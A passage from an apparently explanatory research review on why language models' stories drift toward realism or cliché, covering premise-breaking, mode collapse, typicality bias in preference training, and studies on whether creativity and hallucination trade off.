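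Claude Sonnet 5.5 read harmful records like this in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. The first three evidently understood the rule, because once a record had ruled out the change they needed, Luna and Haiku almost always gave up on it, and Sonnet, when it tried the change, usually said that it would fail. A general reminder under every record reduced harmful reading to 1% for Sonnet, 6% for Luna and 3% for Haiku. A single reminder next to the rule reduced it by only a third to a half.

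In ordinary life, looking at a photo doesn't change what you can do, so the models may have followed a real-world habit. That can't be the whole explanation, since Sonnet read these records more often under the invented rule than without it (56% against 41%). Although the task was planning rather than writing, the results suggest repeating a premise throughout a long story might work better than stating it once.

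### What happens in stories

An early study found a mild version of explaining the premise away. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, questioned nine models, including GPT-4 Turbo, about 885 statements to test whether they were consistent about what is true. They then had four of them write 500-word stories in which a given statement was true. All the stories based on fictional statements had the same plot, in which, for example, unicorns don't exist until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. No story was set in a world where unicorns had always been normal.

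The premise becomes true in these stories, so the models followed the request, but they treated the premise as an exception to our world. In some of Mistral-7B-OpenOrca's stories, the statement remained only one character's belief. Khatun and Brown concluded that the models had no stable picture of a world to alter. A simpler explanation is that discovery is a very common plot, and their prompt allowed it. They used only ten fictional statements, and much newer models have replaced the four they tested, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

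A model may also revert to an earlier version of the story rather than to real-world facts. One story in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) begins with a girl called Kimmy, who lands in Paris and enjoys the sights. The researchers changed the second sentence so that her plane crashes and kills everyone, and asked for a new ending. The base version of the Olmo model wrote that the premise "cannot be fulfilled in the same way". A version trained on example answers gave the original ending, in which Kimmy goes shopping and is very excited. Plane crashes do happen, so realism doesn't explain this result, and the model probably copied the old ending.

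Interactive fiction has a similar problem. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a narrator that undoes what the player has achieved. After the player identifies a suspect who was at the scene, the narrator claims the suspect was never there.

The closest evidence for longer stories comes from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an LLM judge to find contradictions. One category covered broken rules of the story's world, along with errors in its customs and geography. The judge found 0.003 of these errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.104 for GPT-4o. Sonnet's rate is roughly one error in every 26 stories. Core rules that were later broken typically appeared about 24% of the way through a story and were contradicted at about 39%.

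These rates are probably too low. When Li and colleagues tested the judge on stories with 1,000 planted errors, it found only 55% of them. Li and colleagues did not specifically choose prompts with impossible premises, so many of the stories may have had no unusual rule to break. The judge looked for contradictions within each story, not between the story and the real world. One error, in which a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone, does look like an intrusion from our world, but the study doesn't count such cases separately.

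Longer stories are harder to check. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), a judge that reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words misses many of its contradictions. No published test appears to give current models a premise that is false in the real world, ask for a long story, and count how often the story slips back to real-world facts.

### Do models recognise the impossible?

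A model that rejects a premise can probably tell possible events from impossible ones. Llama-3-70B could correct the claim about Washington only because it knew the claim was false. Lepori and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that models break premises because they can't tell the difference.

The researchers studied how a model represents a sentence internally, as a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. They took two nearly identical sentences, such as one about baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and one about baking it inside a sigh (inconceivable), and subtracted one list from the other. What the sentences share, such as the cake, should largely cancel out. They averaged the differences over many pairs to get a *direction* that separates the two kinds of event. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

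Directions found with one set of sentences also worked on others. The other sets included sentences about a different kind of impossible event, such as being born with wings, and pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher." The method worked best in models with at least two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

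The directions also matched human judgments, including cases where people disagreed. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict how many people would call an event possible, and compared this with predictions based on the probability that the model gave to the sentence. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Event | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
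|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| Clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes a road from a cloud, or five hours without sleep from five years. The directions separate both pairs, and they place five days without sleep somewhere between five hours and five years, as people did. Even fairly small models therefore contain information about what is possible that their sentence probabilities don't reveal.

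It is less clear whether models use this information when they write. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that pushing a model's internal activity along these directions changes the text it produces. But in their main experiments, the models only had to read single sentences.

A model that recognises what is impossible in our world could still revert to real-world rules in a story. The toy boat in answer C, for example, does nothing impossible in our world. To catch the mistake, a model has to judge what is possible in the story's world, which Lepori and colleagues did not test.

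Context can at least change how a model represents a word. In one case, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B false medical evidence that described a toaster as a treatment. After about six mentions, the model's internal activity consistently represented "toaster" as a real medical treatment. A similar experiment could test whether reading several pages about the uphill town leads a model to represent a boat drifting down to the sea as impossible.

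## Why might training push models toward the plausible?

Even fairly small models contain information about what is possible, so a lack of knowledge probably isn't why a model drifts back to realism. Training may instead make familiar text more likely than unfamiliar text. This could happen while the base model learns to predict text, or later, when it learns from example answers or people's preferences.

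### Predicting text

A base model learns how often each continuation follows a given text. If a fifth of the stories that open in a certain way contain a dragon, a well-trained base model given that opening should include one about a fifth of the time. Pretraining does not push it to choose the most common continuation every time, and its training data include a lot of fantasy.

The proportions in the training data still matter, though. Rivers run downhill in nearly all writing, including most fantasy, so a base model is trained on far more sentences about streams that descend than about streams that climb. This may make a phrase like "down to the sea" hard to avoid, which would explain the toy boat in answer C, but that is a guess.

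Base models write fairly varied stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories beginning "Once upon a time". An LLM judge gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, so whatever makes assistants' stories so alike probably happens after pretraining.

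### Copying a few kinds of example

The assistants built from those base models wrote less varied stories, and the larger assistants' stories varied least. Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*. Springer and colleagues suggest that example answers cover only a few kinds of story, and that larger models copy them more closely.

The assistants had probably also been through preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples. Springer and colleagues isolated it in a more controlled experiment, training models on sets of about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on stories about fewer topics also wrote about fewer topics.

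Training on example answers doesn't always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate, and that training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. The result depends on the model and the data. Narrow examples also need not be realistic, and a model trained only on stories about wizards would presumably write about wizards.

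### Elias the lighthouse keeper

The best-known case of repetition in models' stories is a lighthouse keeper called Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using bare prompts such as "Write a story." Just over half the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and 26.5% contained "Elias". 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included those two as well as "Mara", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "baker".

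The name Elias appears mainly in Gemini's fiction, while GPT tends to use Mara and OLMo tends to use Elara. Claude hardly ever uses any of the three names, but it uses the word "lighthouse" more than the other models do.

OLMo's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They found 78,958 stories in the post-training data for OLMo 3, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the 11 words. These aren't 3,053 stories about Elias, since a story about a baker or a mayor also counts. The table shows how often four of the words occur, per million words of text:

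| Word | Stories written by OLMo | Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | Novels from 2007 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 6,625 | 108 | 0.0 |
| Elias | 893 | 52.7 | 2.7 |
| lighthouse | 1,959 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| baker | 66 | 11.9 | 20 |

The names Elara and Elias are far more common in the post-training stories than in novels, so post-training is their most likely source. But OLMo uses "Elara" about 60 times as often as it appears in those stories, and "lighthouse" almost 200 times as often. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the words' frequency in the data can't explain how often OLMo uses them.

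Something must have amplified these words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice. The words also become more common in later stages of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives scores.

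Bare prompts such as "Write a story" may also be part of the explanation. Most of the post-training stories come from people's conversations with a chatbot, and many are fan fiction about existing characters, so a request for a story about a cartoon hero won't produce Elias. If lighthouses are common in the few stories that answer bare prompts, their frequency across all the stories would understate how often the model learned to use them for such prompts. Researchers could check this by counting only the stories that answer bare prompts, or by removing all 3,053 stories and retraining the model.

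### A bonus for typical text

Preference training could cause the amplification. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text. They call this *typicality bias* and base the claim on findings from psychology. For example, people tend to like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process as better and more truthful.

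A reward model trained on such judgments would learn the bias too. Zhang and colleagues write its score as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **x** is the prompt, and **y** is an answer to it.
- **r** is the reward, or the score that the answer receives.
- **r_true** is how well the answer really does the task.
- **π_ref(y | x)** is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which serves as the measure of typicality.
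- **α** (alpha) is the weight of the typicality bonus. If it is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score.
- **ε** (epsilon) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Post-training then raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from the base model. A second weight, **β** (beta), sets how strong that limit is. Without a typicality bonus, the best compromise multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r_true/β), which makes better answers more likely.

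The bonus adds another factor, exp(α log π_ref/β), which equals the base probability raised to the power α/β. The base probability is already in the formula once, so the powers add up to 1 + α/β. The noise cancels out because it is the same for every answer to the prompt. The trained model's probabilities, π\*, are therefore proportional to (∝) the following:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

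Any positive bonus makes γ (gamma) greater than 1, which exaggerates the base model's leanings. Suppose a user asks for a story about a village, and the base model favours a story about a baker over an equally good one about a beekeeper by 4 to 1. If α is half of β, then γ is 1.5 and the odds become 4^1.5, or 8 to 1. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the odds become 16 to 1. The beekeeper's share falls from 20% to about 11% in the first case and about 6% in the second.

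The effect is larger when there are many alternatives. If the base model writes about a lighthouse 20% of the time and about each of 80 other subjects 1% of the time, and all the stories are equally good, the lighthouse's share rises to 53% at a power of 1.5 and to 83% at a power of 2.

A less typical story can overcome the bonus if it is sufficiently better. At a power of 2, the beekeeper story needs twice the advantage in r_true that it would need with no bonus to become as likely as the baker story. Typicality therefore matters most where many answers are about equally good, as they often are in fiction.

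This does not fully explain Elias, because the power boosts whatever was already likely, and Elias is rare in the text that base models learn from. But preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers. If those answers had made the lighthouse a modest favourite, preference training could have strengthened that preference. Hamilton and Mimno report counts that fit this account, but they didn't measure how often OLMo wrote about lighthouses after each stage.

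### Do people really reward typicality?

The main evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating.

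The more typical answer tended to win. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in typicality raised the odds of winning by 42% to 47%. In a broader check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

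This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but weaker evidence that raters are biased towards typicality. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, grammar and organisation. A garbled answer is improbable and unhelpful, so it is reasonable to mark it down. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect real differences in quality that the correctness ratings missed. HelpSteer also consists mostly of ordinary requests to an assistant, so it can't show how strong the effect is for fiction. One of the other datasets contains judgments by GPT-4, not people.

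The estimates of α also can't go directly into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 500 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to a weight of about 0.001 on the total. The resulting power would also depend on β, which varies between training runs. The powers of 1.5 and 2 in the examples are therefore illustrations, not estimates for any real model.

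### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee. The idea is that a model that tends to give the most typical reply will produce a particular joke when asked for one, but a varied list when asked for a range of jokes.

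The method increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For stories, the average diversity score rose from 22.2 to 34.7 out of 100. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the dissimilarity between pairs of stories at 3.06, compared with 2.74 for ordinary prompting. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, which suggests that post-training hides much of the variety without destroying it.

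An LLM judge's average score for the stories fell slightly, from 59.3 to 56.5 out of 100. Smaller models' scores tended to fall more, with GPT-4.1-Mini dropping from 50.1 to 43.4. A variant that asked the model to reason first raised diversity further, with a smaller drop in quality on average.

Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asked for all the answers, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or slightly worse. That test included simple questions with many correct answers, which are easier to list than stories. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, asking for a plain list of stories gave a diversity score of 29.6, so more than half of the improvement came without asking for probabilities.

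### Changing the training instead

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the narrowing during training. They first taught a base model to write short labels, such as a topic, a place and a character's name, before each passage. In post-training, they let the model learn to write answers that fit the labels but blocked it from learning which labels were common in the example answers. When asked for a story, the model first picked labels that were nearly as varied as the base model's, then wrote a story to match.

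This 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between ordinary post-training and the base model. Its accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. In one comparison, an ordinary model wrote about a girl called Alice in a tiny cottage, while the new one set its story in Baghdad. However, developers must add the labels from the start, because adding them only in post-training recovered much less of the variety.

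Other remedies change the preference data or the reward. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which trains models on good but rare answers, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

More targeted fixes can backfire. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied repeated names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. When the researchers banned the most overused names, the models began repeating new ones, and the share of names found in official registers of real people fell by more than half. Asking for several sets of names with probabilities and favouring the sets that a model had used least worked better. It cut the chance that two characters picked at random shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

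The ban made the names less realistic without stopping the repetition, so a model can be repetitive without being realistic.

### Models and professional writers

If post-training makes models favour typical text more strongly, their stories should also be less surprising than stories by skilled writers. Sui (2026) tested this in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, using 28 models and two collections of fiction, one from the *New Yorker* and one from workshops for skilled writers. Each model read a story up to a certain point and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. It then scored its own continuation and the author's sentence for *surprisal*, which is higher when the words are less probable.

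The author's sentences had two to four times the surprisal of the model's own. The ratio was about 2.1 to 2.3 for base models and usually rose after post-training. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, it rose from 2.21 to 3.90. The increase was statistically significant in 18 of 22 comparisons between a base model and its assistant. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The size of the gap is misleading, however, because each model scored its own writing, and a model naturally assigns high probability to its own sentences. When Sui had a separate model score the work of four assistants, the authors' sentences were still more surprising, but by only 2% to 16%.

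Another of Sui's measures, which compares how predictable a sentence is with and without the preceding story, held up better. Models' sentences depended more on what came before, while professional writers more often introduced something the story so far did not suggest. This difference remained under the separate scorer and was about 25% larger for creative writing than for essays or news. But post-training had a less consistent effect on this measure, increasing it significantly in only 14 of the 22 comparisons. Sui's evidence that models are more predictable than professional writers is therefore stronger than the evidence that post-training made them so.

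Sui attributes part of the effect of post-training to the limit on how far a model can move from its starting point. But Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a stronger limit, meaning a larger β, brings γ closer to 1 and preserves more of the base model's variety. On that account, the bonus in the reward causes the loss of variety, and the limit helps to reduce it.

A model that wrote more like a *New Yorker* author would be less predictable, but it wouldn't necessarily write about anything impossible.

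### When the cliché is a dragon

All of these causes predict that models will write clichés. They predict realism only where the cliché happens to be realistic.

Hamilton and Mimno's main example is a story by Gemini in which Elias's lighthouse sends signals to the stars. He tends a ball of captured nebula instead of an oil lamp. The story is about as typical as a model's story can be, but it is impossible. Zhang and colleagues illustrate mode collapse with a joke that a model tells five times in a row, about a coffee that goes to the police after being "mugged".

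The same formula can favour either kind of story. If a base model is four times as likely to choose a dragon as a greedy landlord for the villain of a fairy tale, a power of 2 makes the dragon 16 times as likely. For a story about a town, the formula might favour the landlord instead. This could explain why the models in *Style over Story* favoured both cities and surreal rooms, if both are typical of the fiction they learned from.

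Typicality also depends on the prompt. When a user asks for a town where water flows uphill, the most typical answers probably keep that premise, since stories usually stick to the premise they open with. A typicality bonus would then favour a predictable story about such a town, perhaps with an old mill keeper called Elias, but not obviously answer B, where the slope is an optical illusion. Answer C is easier to explain, because a common phrase about rivers can slip into one sentence even when the rest of the story keeps the premise.

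To test for a separate pull toward realism, researchers would have to hold typicality constant. They could collect pairs of stories that answer the same prompt, are equally well written and have the same probability under a base model, but differ in whether their events could happen. If people or reward models still rated the possible story higher, that would be evidence of a realism bonus on top of the typicality bonus. Lepori and colleagues' method could help sort the events, since it doesn't rely on sentence probability.

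Researchers could also give the same impossible premises to one model after each stage of its training. If the model more often explained an uphill river as an optical illusion, or made it flow downhill, after a particular stage, that would suggest the stage was a cause. The comparison would need to include fairy-tale prompts, because the typical response to those is magical. If post-training made even those stories more realistic, a preference for typical responses couldn't be the reason.

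Training for truthfulness might also push models toward the plausible. Developers train assistants to avoid false statements and to correct users' mistakes. If few of the training examples involve fiction, a model might learn a general habit of returning to the facts and carry it into stories. Sui suggests something close to this hypothesis, arguing that efforts to reduce hallucination also make fiction less uncertain, but the study measured surprise and did not vary how much truthfulness training a model received.

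Existing results are mixed. Llama keeps answering that George Washington lived in the United States, which looks like a habit of favouring the plausible, although that prompt never mentioned fiction. But models that have presumably had a lot of truthfulness training still invent very strange aliens on request, and Gemini puts a nebula in a lighthouse without being asked. If the habit exists, it must be weak or limited to certain kinds of request.

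Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same base model identically, except that only one would also be trained to avoid and correct false statements. Both would then write stories from impossible premises. If the copy trained for truthfulness explained away or dropped more of the premises, researchers could train a third copy whose truthfulness examples included requests for fiction, to see whether it learned when to depart from the facts.

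## Are invention and fabrication the same tendency?

If invention and fabrication come from the same tendency, developers can't reduce fabrication without making models less inventive, and training against false statements could make fiction more realistic. A model that makes up a town where water flows uphill is doing something similar to a model that makes up a court case for a lawyer's brief. Both describe something they never learned as fact, and the main difference is that only the first was asked to make something up.

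*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) raised the possibility that some hallucinations contain useful creativity. Two later studies give more direct evidence on the link between the two, but their results seem to conflict. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) disabled parts that two models used to write creative stories, and the models then got more factual questions right. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 79 models and found that the more imaginative ones tended to fabricate less.

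### Why there might be a trade-off

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model that produces more original text will also produce more errors, because unlikely words lead to both. A program usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws unlikely words.

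A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 90% and Sydney 10%. At a temperature of 2, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the model answers "Sydney" 25% of the time. If the model is choosing a hero for a story, and gives a baker 90% and a beekeeper 10%, the beekeeper's probability also rises to 25%. The higher temperature that makes the story less predictable therefore also makes the factual answer less reliable.

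He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, observed this effect in Llama models. They chose factual questions with at least three correct answers, asked each one 50 times, and measured creativity by the variety of correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave more varied correct answers at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6, but also more wrong ones. This is a very narrow kind of creativity, since only correct answers counted.

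The argument has a weakness, which Mohsin and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model may be unsure of the next word because it doesn't know a fact, or because a story could continue in many good ways. Choosing an unlikely word causes errors only in the first case. A model that could tell the two cases apart could avoid unlikely words when stating facts and still use them in stories. Mohsin and colleagues say that models have no explicit way of doing this. But models do respond to the kind of request they get. In AlienBench, one sentence of instruction more than doubled how far the models' aliens departed from Earth's animals.

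Mohsin and colleagues also express the trade-off as an equation:

A + αC = κ

Here A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is the weight of creativity relative to accuracy, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. But the fixed total is assumed rather than derived or measured, so the equation restates the trade-off without supporting it.

Some versions of the argument also depend on a very broad definition of "hallucination". *When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* (2026) describes a base model that invented a cylinder to reconcile "square" and "circle", while a version trained on contradictory data only repeated the two shapes. The paper calls the cylinder a hallucination and suggests that current alignment methods may be suppressing such creativity. But the cylinder is a good solution, because it can look square from the side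 and round from the end. If everything beyond the prompt counts as hallucination, reducing hallucination reduces invention by definition.

### Disabling the parts that help with stories

Glazer and colleagues tested the connection inside two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models process text in layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and an *MLP*, a larger block that further processes each word's representation. The researchers treated each attention head and each quarter of an MLP block as a separate component.

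To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average output over a set of reference texts. The component then contributes the same thing whatever the model is reading. They did this to each component in turn and measured how much the model's creative writing suffered on two tests:

- **Creative Short Story** gives the model three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and asks for a story of up to five sentences that avoids the obvious plot (in this case, filling up a vehicle). Its *surprise* score measures how much the meaning changes from one sentence to the next.
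- **CS4** asks the model to revise a story so that it meets between 7 and 39 constraints. GPT-4 judges the result.

Glazer and colleagues labelled the ten components that mattered most across both tests "creativity-critical". They then removed these one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Several removals raised accuracy well beyond what the researchers saw when they removed 200 random components. With one component missing, for example, Qwen correctly named Germany instead of Italy as the host of the 2006 World Cup. The models still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, and their answers stayed about the same length, so the gains don't seem to come from a general change in their writing. However, the researchers report gains only for the components that stood out from the random ones, so the rest of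 the ten may have had little effect on accuracy.

In another experiment, they turned creativity up and down. By comparing a model's internal activity on creative stories and on straightforward ones from the same words, they found a direction for creativity, much as Lepori and colleagues did for impossible events. Adding the direction to the model's activity pushes it toward creative writing, and subtracting it does the opposite. These are some of the results, with accuracy measured on TriviaQA:

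| Strength of the push | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 (no push) | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1.5 (toward creativity) | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 (toward creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Pushing the models away from creativity raised accuracy by four to five percentage points and cut surprise by about a quarter, which is consistent with a trade-off. The results of pushing them toward creativity are less convincing. The strongest push lowered accuracy by 6 points for Llama and 11 for Qwen, but raised surprise by only 12% and 5%. At +1.5, both models were less accurate than normal and their stories were slightly less surprising.

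Glazer and colleagues also found that the direction separating wrong answers from right ones was similar to the creativity direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen. As a control, they compared the creativity direction with one separating positive from negative film reviews. The similarity was −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. Film review sentiment was supposed to be unrelated to creativity, so Qwen's 0.74 may be weaker evidence of a link than it looks.

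These experiments may have changed something other than the tendency to invent. Only the creative prompts, not the straightforward ones, included an instruction to avoid the obvious story. The obvious answer to a trivia question is usually correct, so making a model avoid obvious answers would cause errors even if it had no effect on the tendency to invent. The surprise score is also higher for stories that jump between topics, whether or not anything impossible happens in them. Because the factual tests used only short questions, they can't show whether a model with these components removed would be more likely to explain away a river that flows uphill.

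### Scoring imagination and hallucination in the same answer

In a test called Whiteboard, Tang and colleagues gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models from 18 companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each prompt once, which produced 6,229 usable answers. A program scored every answer for both imagination and hallucination, using fixed rules and measures of similarity in meaning instead of an LLM judge.

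The seven kinds of imagination are making unusual associations, solving practical problems with limited tools, working out the consequences of an impossible premise, writing a story within a set of facts, forming hypotheses from evidence, writing code under restrictions, and drawing analogies. The ten kinds of hallucination include adding unsupported details, breaking the logic of the premise, citing the wrong evidence, and treating an analogy as literal fact. Most of these hallucinations concern what the prompt supports rather than what is true.

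Whiteboard's main innovation is its *gate*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the prompt supports the answer's departures. The program multiplies the raw imagination score by this number:

gated imagination = raw imagination × gate

The gate multiplies the raw score, so an answer with a raw score of 0.8 keeps 0.72 if the gate is 0.9, but only 0.08 if the gate is 0.1. For an impossible premise, the gate measures whether the answer is consistent with the premise, and for a story, whether it obeys the prompt's constraints. A strange answer therefore scores well only if the premise or prompt allows its strangeness.

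One prompt says that every cup remembers the last drink poured into it and that everything else about the world stays normal. In one answer, people stop sharing cups, and parents throw away cups that have held allergens. The program gave it the top score for imagination and found no broken logic. In another prompt, footsteps leave marks that glow for a minute. One answer described flooring that strengthens or hides the glow and security systems that detect it. The program gave that answer the top score for imagination but also the highest score for broken logic, because the prompt did not mention machines that could read or amplify the glow. This seems too strict. An ordinary camera can detect light, so a security system that uses the glow follows from the premise, just as flood walls follow from water that runs uphill.

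Tang and colleagues looked for a trade-off by pairing each of the seven kinds of imagination with nine of the ten kinds of hallucination, which gave 63 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the correlation across models three times, using raw imagination scores, gated scores, and adjusted scores that also subtract part of the hallucination score. Of these 189 correlations, 23 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests and controlled for general capability and for components the scores share. All but one of the 23 were negative, meaning that models with more of that kind of imagination had less of that kind of hallucination.

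The same pairs often appear more than once, so the 23 correlations cover only 10 of the 63 pairs. Most pairs showed no reliable relationship in either direction. These are some of the strongest:

| Kind of imagination | Kind of hallucination | Raw | Gated | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing analogies | Treating the analogy as literal fact | Not significant | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| Forming hypotheses | Citing wrong or missing evidence | Not significant | −0.51 | −0.69 |
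| Writing a story within a set of facts | Adding unsupported details | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.56 |
| Working out an impossible premise | Breaking logic or physics | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.61 |

The pattern also held within each of the 55 prompts where scores varied enough to test. Models that scored higher for imagination tended to score lower for hallucination, with a median correlation of −0.63. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is the "antidote" to hallucination.

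### Does the scoring produce the result?

The gate may create part of the negative relationship between imagination and hallucination scores. If a story adds details that the prompt rules out, the gate can lower its imagination score while the same details raise its hallucination score. Subtracting hallucination from imagination to get the adjusted scores can also make the correlation more negative. The strongest correlation, for analogies, is significant only with the gated and adjusted scores. But six negative correlations are significant with the raw scores, so the gate can't explain the whole relationship.

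Even the raw scores may have some of the result built in. In the story task, staying within the supplied facts counts toward imagination, and going beyond them counts toward hallucination. The two are nearly opposites, but Tang and colleagues measure them separately, so their control for shared ingredients removes almost nothing. They acknowledge that their controls can't fully rule out correlations created by the formulas. The results also depend on the scoring tools. In tests on an earlier set of prompts, only a minority of the main correlations survived when the researchers changed the lists of common answers and the model that measures similarity in meaning.

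Differences in general capability could also explain the correlation. A stronger model may have better ideas and also follow instructions more carefully, even if neither causes the other. Across all kinds of imagination and hallucination combined, the correlation is about −0.41, but it shrinks to −0.09 after controlling for capability. The results for individual prompts don't settle this, because they all compare the same 79 models, and a stronger model could do better on every prompt.

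Tang and colleagues reply that their capability measure partly measures imagination, so controlling for it may remove some of the real relationship. When a model had no score on a public leaderboard, they used the average of its other imagination scores. They add that the 22 negative correlations for specific pairs survived the same control. Some became much weaker, though, such as the gated correlation between story writing and contradicting the prompt's context, which fell from −0.53 to −0.33.

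Human ratings give the negative relationship only weak support. Two people rated 6,640 answers from 0 to 4 for imagination and for hallucination, meaning unsupported content. Their average ratings correlated with the program's scores at 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination, so the program measured something people recognise. But the human ratings of imagination and hallucination correlated with each other at only −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11), which is compatible with a moderate negative relationship or with none. A single rating for each property may also be too coarse to show patterns that affect only certain kinds of imagination.

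Whiteboard therefore gives good reason to doubt that more imaginative models generally fabricate more, but much weaker reason to think that imagination prevents fabrication.

### How both studies could be right

A language model could face a trade-off between accuracy and creativity even if better models do better on both. Similarly, a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes, yet fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled. Glazer and colleagues changed one model at a time, whereas Tang and colleagues compared different models. In terms of Mohsin and colleagues' equation, each model might have its own κ, with better models having a larger one.

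The two studies also measured different kinds of error. Glazer and colleagues counted wrong answers to trivia questions, which test what a model remembers from training. Whiteboard mostly supplies the relevant facts and checks whether the model stays within them. A model might be bad at remembering who hosted a World Cup but good at keeping a story consistent with a page of facts.

Researchers could connect the two studies by pushing a single model toward creativity while it answers Whiteboard's prompts. If raw novelty and unsupported details both rose in the same answers, that would be much better evidence that invention and fabrication share a mechanism. If only novelty rose, the loss of accuracy on trivia would probably have another cause, such as the model avoiding obvious answers.

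### Training a model to make unusual connections

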